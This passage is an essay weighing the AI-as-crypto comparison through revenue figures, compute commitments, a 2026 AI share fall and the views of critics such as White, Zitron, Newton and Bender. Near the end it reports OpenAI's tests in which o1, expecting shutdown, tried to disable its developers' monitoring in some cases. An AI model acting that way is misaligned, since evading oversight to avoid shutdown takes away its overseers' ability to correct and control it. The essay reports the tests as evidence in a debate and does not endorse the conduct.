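OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In September investors heard that its annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, was approaching $70 billion, but the figure given in October was almost $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the gap to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

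Leaving out cloud partners' cut of sales would lower Anthropic's revenue by only around 8%. A Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* found that Anthropic pays these partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that such sales made up half its revenue last year. Even by OpenAI's more cautious method, its annualised revenue had grown from $20 billion at the start of the year. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company expects to reach $70 billion by year-end.

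Crypto companies also make money, so revenue alone does not distinguish the two industries. The exchange Coinbase took in about $7.8 billion in 2021, mostly from trading fees. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. Its issuer invests the dollars buyers pay for it and keeps the interest. Tether, the largest issuer, reported a profit of more than $13 billion for 2024.

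People pay for AI and crypto for different reasons. Coinbase's customers were mostly buying tokens they hoped would rise in price, and when prices fell in 2022 its revenue dropped to about $3.2 billion. Stablecoins are a partial exception, because some people use them to send money abroad or to hold dollars where the local currency is unreliable. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text and other data its models process. Customers use up that processing, so they can't resell it at a profit, and they will buy more only if what they bought before seemed worth having.

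Doctorow's answer resembles Castor and Gerard's complaint about managers who believe the sales pitch. He told Salon that the promise of a workplace without workers is attractive enough to sell AI that cannot do the workers' jobs. If he is right, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from managers acting on that hope. That could explain a first contract, or a year of contracts. It explains less well why programmers keep using tokens on work whose results they can test. But some customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, and they would buy less if it ran out.

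### Commitments and circular financing

The writer Ed Zitron has made the most persistent financial case against AI companies, in his newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs almost nothing, but every AI query uses chips and electricity, so an AI company may lose more money as it grows. In *The Subprime AI Crisis* (2024), he argued that AI companies were selling below cost to customers who would find it hard to leave when prices rose. In *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* (2025), he calculated that a few large technology companies would have invested about $560 billion in two years to make around $35 billion from AI.

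Anthropic, which was not among those companies, has now earned almost that much in nine months. Prices have so far fallen. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Zitron was too pessimistic about demand, but the price cuts don't help his opponents much, since a company that has to keep cutting prices will find it harder to earn back what it has invested.

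His argument is stronger for future spending. Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to computing power and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The company takes in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. This comparison overstates the problem because the payments are spread over years and revenue is growing. If revenue doubled and then stopped growing, the commitments would equal between six and seven years of revenue.

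The payments due soon are a better guide to the immediate danger. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion of the total within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and must also pay its staff. Some of the new capacity will replace the expensive short-term computing. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its November stock-market listing raised another $117.6 billion before fees. It can pay next year's bills even if growth stalls, but it cannot pay the whole $900.9 billion without far more revenue.

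Part of the new money came from Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic (2026) announced that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC had bought $26.0 billion of its shares. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia's investment can come back to Nvidia as chip sales and make demand for its chips look stronger than it is. If Anthropic ran short of money, Nvidia would lose both a customer and part of its investment.

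These deals inflate the suppliers' revenue more than Anthropic's, which comes mainly from people and companies using its models. The $26.0 billion is also less than a quarter of the $119.5 billion that the share sales raised. So the deals make a crash more likely to spread from one company to another, but they are poor evidence that the demand is fake.

Other companies have made such promises too. The European Central Bank estimated in November that, in the second quarter of 2026, large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments that American accounting rules keep off their balance sheets. The bank's economists warned that these commitments can act like debt, because a company that has signed a long lease for an unfinished data centre will owe the rent whether or not it finds customers. They drew parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles but did not conclude that AI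 was in a bubble.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors had already become nervous. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November alone. The broader S&P 500 index fell 11.6% over the same weeks, so the losses already extended beyond chip companies.

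Anthropic listed in the middle of the fall in AI stocks. It sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, or 30 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The next day they dropped as low as $85.12, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026). On 4 December they rose 11% to close at $91.88, so they had closed just under $83 the day before. At $91.88, investors who bought at the offer price had gained about 11%, while those who bought at the opening price had lost about 18%.

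AI shares did not always move together. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one day when they diverged, 25 November. One day's trading proves very little, but a company that sells chips faces different risks from one that rents them to run its models. If overbuying makes chips cheap, Nvidia suffers but Anthropic's costs fall.

Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge have tried to measure how closely the boom resembles earlier bubbles. From about 796,000 articles in *The Economist*, they used language models to identify some 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance and to score each for signs such as talk of speculation. They then fed the scores into three statistical models. One gave a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026, compared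 with 94% for the period before the dotcom crash, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*.

One of the three models put the risk of an AI bubble at 97%, the figure that made the headlines and that *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) leads with. The other two gave about 40%, according to *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (Techkoll, 2026). That is still far above the historical average, but the range suggests that the answer depends heavily on the choice of model. Financial journalists' articles have implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months, around four times how often one happens, according to *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026). The economists allow for this by looking for warnings well above the usual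 level. Their index is therefore a reasonable measure of alarm, but it doesn't measure whether the product works.

The study's 22 past bubbles include the railway mania of the 1840s. People kept using trains after investors lost their money, just as they kept using the internet after 2000. A share price depends on the profits investors expect, so it can collapse while sales are still rising, if sales rise more slowly than investors had hoped or if competition holds prices down. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% is high for almost any company, but an investor who had paid a price based on 144% would be disappointed. The crash claim could therefore be right about shares even though the usefulness claim is wrong.

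### What a crash would leave

In 2023 Doctorow expected a crash to leave behind small models that run on ordinary computers, and many people trained in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for building AI. He worried that developers had made the small models from large ones, which nobody would be able to afford after the crash. Losing access to large models looks less likely now. A buyer who bought a bankrupt company's servers cheaply would also take over paying customers, without having to meet all of the old commitments. Companies have also published complete models far stronger than those of 2023, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can keep running them whatever happens to their developers.

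A crash would leave a more mixed set of physical assets. Unlike the optical fibre of the dotcom years, AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. Buildings and grid connections last longer, and a new industry can take them over, as AI companies did when they rented them from crypto miners.

Some of the damage would also last. Doctorow told Salon that a company's workers and suppliers collectively hold its practical knowledge, which takes a long time to rebuild. An employer that replaces a department with an AI system may not be able to hire the department back if the system turns out to be too expensive or does the job badly.

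## How the comparison fits into wider criticism of AI hype

Molly White, who runs a website listing crypto's frauds and failures, at first dismissed AI as more or less useless. Her early tests had gone badly, and after years of writing about crypto, which was nearly all hype, she found it easy to assume AI was the same. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024), she explains why she no longer thought AI was useless but still objected to the AI industry.

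### White's costs and benefits

White spent longer with the tools and found some of them handy. Anthropic's Claude proofread an issue of her newsletter and listed eight problems, five of them real. ChatGPT wrote a short program to convert her list of favourite blogs into another file format, and it ran once she added her file's name. She switched off GitHub's coding assistant while writing a browser extension because it suggested so much plausible code that didn't work. She compares the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern.

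White weighs these benefits against the electricity and water that models consume, and the poor pay of contractors who label training data and sort through traumatic material. Companies train models on people's work without asking them. Freelance writers lose clients who think ChatGPT is good enough, and people use AI for deepfakes and harassment. She also doubts that some of the benefits are worth having. For example, if one person uses AI to write an email and another uses AI to read it, the email may have been unnecessary. She concludes that the harms are much larger than the benefits.

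White doesn't quantify the benefits or the harms, and doing so would be hard because the user gets most of the benefit while many of the harms fall on other people. A tool can be well worth its price to a programmer and still do more harm than good overall.

White judges blockchains in the same way. She thinks they suit a few purposes, such as irreversible payments, but she doesn't much want those uses. She finds AI more useful than blockchains but calls its costs "similarly monstrous". She therefore accepts part of the comparison but rejects the claim that AI has no real use. She also warns that critics who dismiss AI outright lose readers who have tried it and found it helpful.

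Some of her judgements about what AI can do are out of date. She wrote that language models could not come up with new ideas, but AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. She also wrote that nobody could build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on something "kind of useful". By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had combined annualised revenue of more than $110 billion. AI had probably become more than kind of useful by then, though she may instead have been wrong about what an industry of that size needs.

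White's objections about consent and labour have held up better, since a stronger model does nothing for the people whose work went into it. Heavier use also increases AI's drawbacks along with its benefits, so her 2024 assessment of whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks needs redoing, and could still come out against AI. In 2026 White reported on the two industries' campaign money, where it matters little whether the product works.

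### Critics who hardly need crypto

Most of the case that linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna make against AI hype in *The AI Con* (2025) does not depend on crypto. They wrote the book to help readers resist hype, and hoped to "inhibit the next tech bubble". The excerpt *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* traces AI hype back to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers sought Cold War funding with huge claims and little evidence. It mentions crypto only in connection with the money Bankman-Fried put into Anthropic.

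Bender is known for calling language models "stochastic parrots". On this view, a model learns which words tend to go together, and readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent language coming from someone who means it. Joseph Weizenbaum had been alarmed by a similar reaction to ELIZA, his 1960s chatbot. People readily credited it with a mind, although it mostly turned their statements into questions.

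Bender and Hanna argue that the harm from AI usually comes from overselling it. In 2017 Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post after Facebook's software translated "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and nobody asked an Arabic speaker. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a thief.

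Neither case involved a chatbot. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" covers unrelated technologies, and that grouping them together is itself part of the marketing. If so, Williams's arrest is poor evidence about ChatGPT but much better evidence about what happens when officials trust a machine because of its marketing. Bender also holds that separate, purpose-built systems do these jobs. That is true of face matching and protein folding, but less true of language models, since one model can translate a letter, write a program and work on a proof.

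Bender and Hanna accept that some AI tools are well tested and have a proper place, including spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need a closer look.

The comparison fits the views of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan even less well, because they call advanced AI transformative. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) sorts opinion along two scales: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. Many AI chief executives score high on potential and low on obstacles, while people who want to protect existing professions and rules do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how drug testing could become faster.

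Someone who thinks AI has no real use has little reason to ask about obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues do not accept claims about AI uncritically, though. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, used its title phrase for AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". The phrase describes particular products, and it fits many of those that regulators have pursued. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) then classed AI with electricity and the internet. The education writer Audrey Watters, who thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised, asks what had changed (*Refusing "Normal Technology"*, 2026). Part of the answer is in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where Narayanan and Kapoor say they had moved from AI's present effects to its medium-term ones. Both judgements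 can be true, because a school can buy a worthless product this year even if the technology changes education over the next twenty years.

Watters considers AI a major problem for society whether or not it works. A critic who takes that position does not need to claim anything about AI's usefulness.

### Newton, Zitron and the charge of false comfort

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton accused many AI critics of fooling themselves. His Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divides critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it "is real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp. He thought the first camp took comfort in believing that AI would disappear within months and that language models would "soon go the way of NFTs". He acknowledged that they rarely said this, so he was partly arguing against a view he had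 inferred.

Newton's evidence was that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, that technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that people were already using AI for tasks such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. The spending is the weakest evidence of the three, because the size of an investment doesn't show whether it is a mistake. Newton himself noted that investors had been wrong about crypto.

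Newton's main target was Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who had publicised questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. GPT-4 correctly answered the ones that earlier versions had missed. Marcus told Newton that developers train new models on the published examples, and that the models still get slight variations wrong. That may well explain some of the improvement, but it cannot explain proofs of previously unsolved problems. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called parts of the essay "dead-on" but thought it among the most poorly considered that Newton had written.

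Ongweso (2024) complained in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* that Newton only alluded to the dangers. Newton did cite one figure, from Amazon's security chief, who had reported that attempted cyberattacks on the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. But the figure counts all attempts, so it doesn't show how many involved AI.

The political scientist Dave Karpf thought Newton was judging the two sides' mistakes unequally. Sceptics had underestimated AI, but its promoters had been wrong about things that mattered more. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf argues that people should be stricter with a wrong prediction when there is more power and money behind it. This is a good rule for deciding whom to hold to account, but it is less helpful for working out what AI can do, because people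 with little power can be just as wrong about that.

In March 2025, Ed Zitron published a long reply objecting to Newton's portrait of critics as people "having fun". He accused Newton and Kevin Roose, who present a podcast together, of running a marketing campaign for AI, and said that Newton had previously hyped the metaverse and Roose a penguin-themed NFT project. This accusation applies the claim about crypto's promoters to journalists. Karpf also disagreed with Newton but credited him with good judgement about crypto people. According to a summary by Best of AI, Zitron also argued that generative AI lacked profitable uses and that scepticism takes more effort and courage than optimism.

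Newton and Zitron were partly arguing about different things. Newton called AI "real" if it was a genuine innovation that could probably support a large and profitable industry, which combines a question about the technology with one about money. In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, the writer Max Read separates journalists who doubt that the technology can do what its makers say from those who find it impressive but doubt that anyone will make money from it. Zitron's best arguments are about money. Newton has turned out to be right about the technology, but the dispute about money is still open because AI companies have promised to spend far more than they earn.

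### Criti-hype and its opposite

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already coined the word "criti-hype" for a different failing, in which critics accept the promoter's account of what a product can do but call the result bad instead of good. Advertising on Facebook is a standard example. The company wants investors to believe that it can make people buy things, so a critic who warns that Facebook controls minds is repeating the sales pitch. Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* that Doctorow, who wrote about Vinsel's idea in 2021, calls this supposed power a "mind-control ray".

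The crypto comparison mostly avoids this fault, because people who call AI the new NFT don't take OpenAI's word for what its models can do. They are more prone to the opposite mistake of assuming that if promoters exaggerate, there must be little behind their claims. White noticed herself doing this and went back to test the tools. Both mistakes let critics judge the tools without testing them, by relying on either current press releases or what happened in the last boom.

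"Criti-hype" also describes where a critic got a claim, so the claim may still be true. Someone who warned in early 2023 that AI would soon solve famous mathematical problems could easily have been accused of criti-hype, but would have been right.

According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has since also complained that academics worried about technology's harms too often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet, and neglect what is hurting people now. This complaint applies less to critics of AI than it once did, because so many people now use AI.

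### Useless and harmful at once

The claim that AI has no real use is awkward for the artists who helped start the comparison, because they feared losing work to "good enough" AI pictures. If a studio gains by switching to those pictures, AI is useful at least to the studio, however bad it is for illustrators.

White blames lost jobs on managers who believe AI companies' hype without seeming to understand what their workers do. Karpf makes a more general argument. He separates technologies that do harm by working as intended on a larger scale from those that do harm by spreading through important institutions before anyone has fixed their faults. His example of the second kind is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Police departments spent millions on it, and a 2024 audit found that it wasted New York officers' time.

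This explanation covers some lost jobs but probably not most of the ones the artists feared. A magazine that replaces its illustrators with AI and loses readers has made a mistake and may hire people again, but one that keeps its readers has no reason to. The illustrators are out of work in both cases, and exposing the hype helps only in the first. Newton's charge of false comfort is strongest in the second, because an illustrator who is told that AI will collapse as NFTs did might put off retraining or bargaining with her clients until it is too late.

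AI can also do harm when it works poorly. Castor and Gerard write that the American screenwriters on strike in 2023 suspected studios would have a chatbot produce a poor script, then pay a writer less to repair it than to write one from scratch. Even a bad script could cut writers' pay this way, as long as a studio could call it a first draft.

The complaint that companies trained models on artists' work without permission doesn't depend on how good the models are, though artists lose more if the copies sell. NFTs caused little of this kind of harm, and apart from the effects of their electricity use, people could avoid most of the damage by not buying them. An illustrator cannot protect her job by refusing to use AI.

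### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Castor and Gerard thought warnings about AI destroying humanity were largely part of the sales pitch. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and proposed that the government license large developers such as OpenAI. Around the same time he said OpenAI would leave Europe if it disliked the rules there. Castor and Gerard concluded that he wanted a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that protect an established company from new competitors. A product that might end the world also sounds powerful enough to invest in, and people worried about that pay less attention to what AI companies are doing to workers.

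Castor and Gerard also looked at who funded the warnings about AI. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement that year which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 90% of the centre's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In their view, the same small group of technology funders was behind both the statement and the AI industry. They noted that Bankman-Fried also believed in AI doom.

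This is a reasonable case against Altman. As Castor and Gerard point out, nobody was meant to take him at his word and shut OpenAI down. The case is weaker against others who give the same warning. Castor and Gerard call Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had given it for many years, "completely sincere", though his institute uses it to raise money. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made much of modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that a researcher named Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". People who leave an AI company in this way have little to gain from making its products sound powerful, unless they have kept shares.

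People who sincerely believe their predictions about AI can still be wrong. Karpf recalls that Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Bender and Hanna describe a Senate forum in late 2023 at which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna argue that such numbers rest on fantasy and let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while they ignore people like Robert Williams. The wide range of answers suggests that nobody had a reliable way to estimate the probability, but it doesn't suggest that the probability is zero.

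Newton also cites more concrete evidence from OpenAI's own tests of its o1 model in 2024. When the model was pursuing a goal and had information suggesting that its developers would shut it down, it tried to disable their monitoring in 5% of cases. OpenAI had given it a great deal of freedom to misbehave. Other researchers can run similar tests, and their results don't depend on whether OpenAI published its own to look impressive.

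The history of crypto is little help in judging these warnings, because crypto's promoters usually played down the risks of what they sold, as Bankman-Fried did when he told his customers that their deposits were safe.
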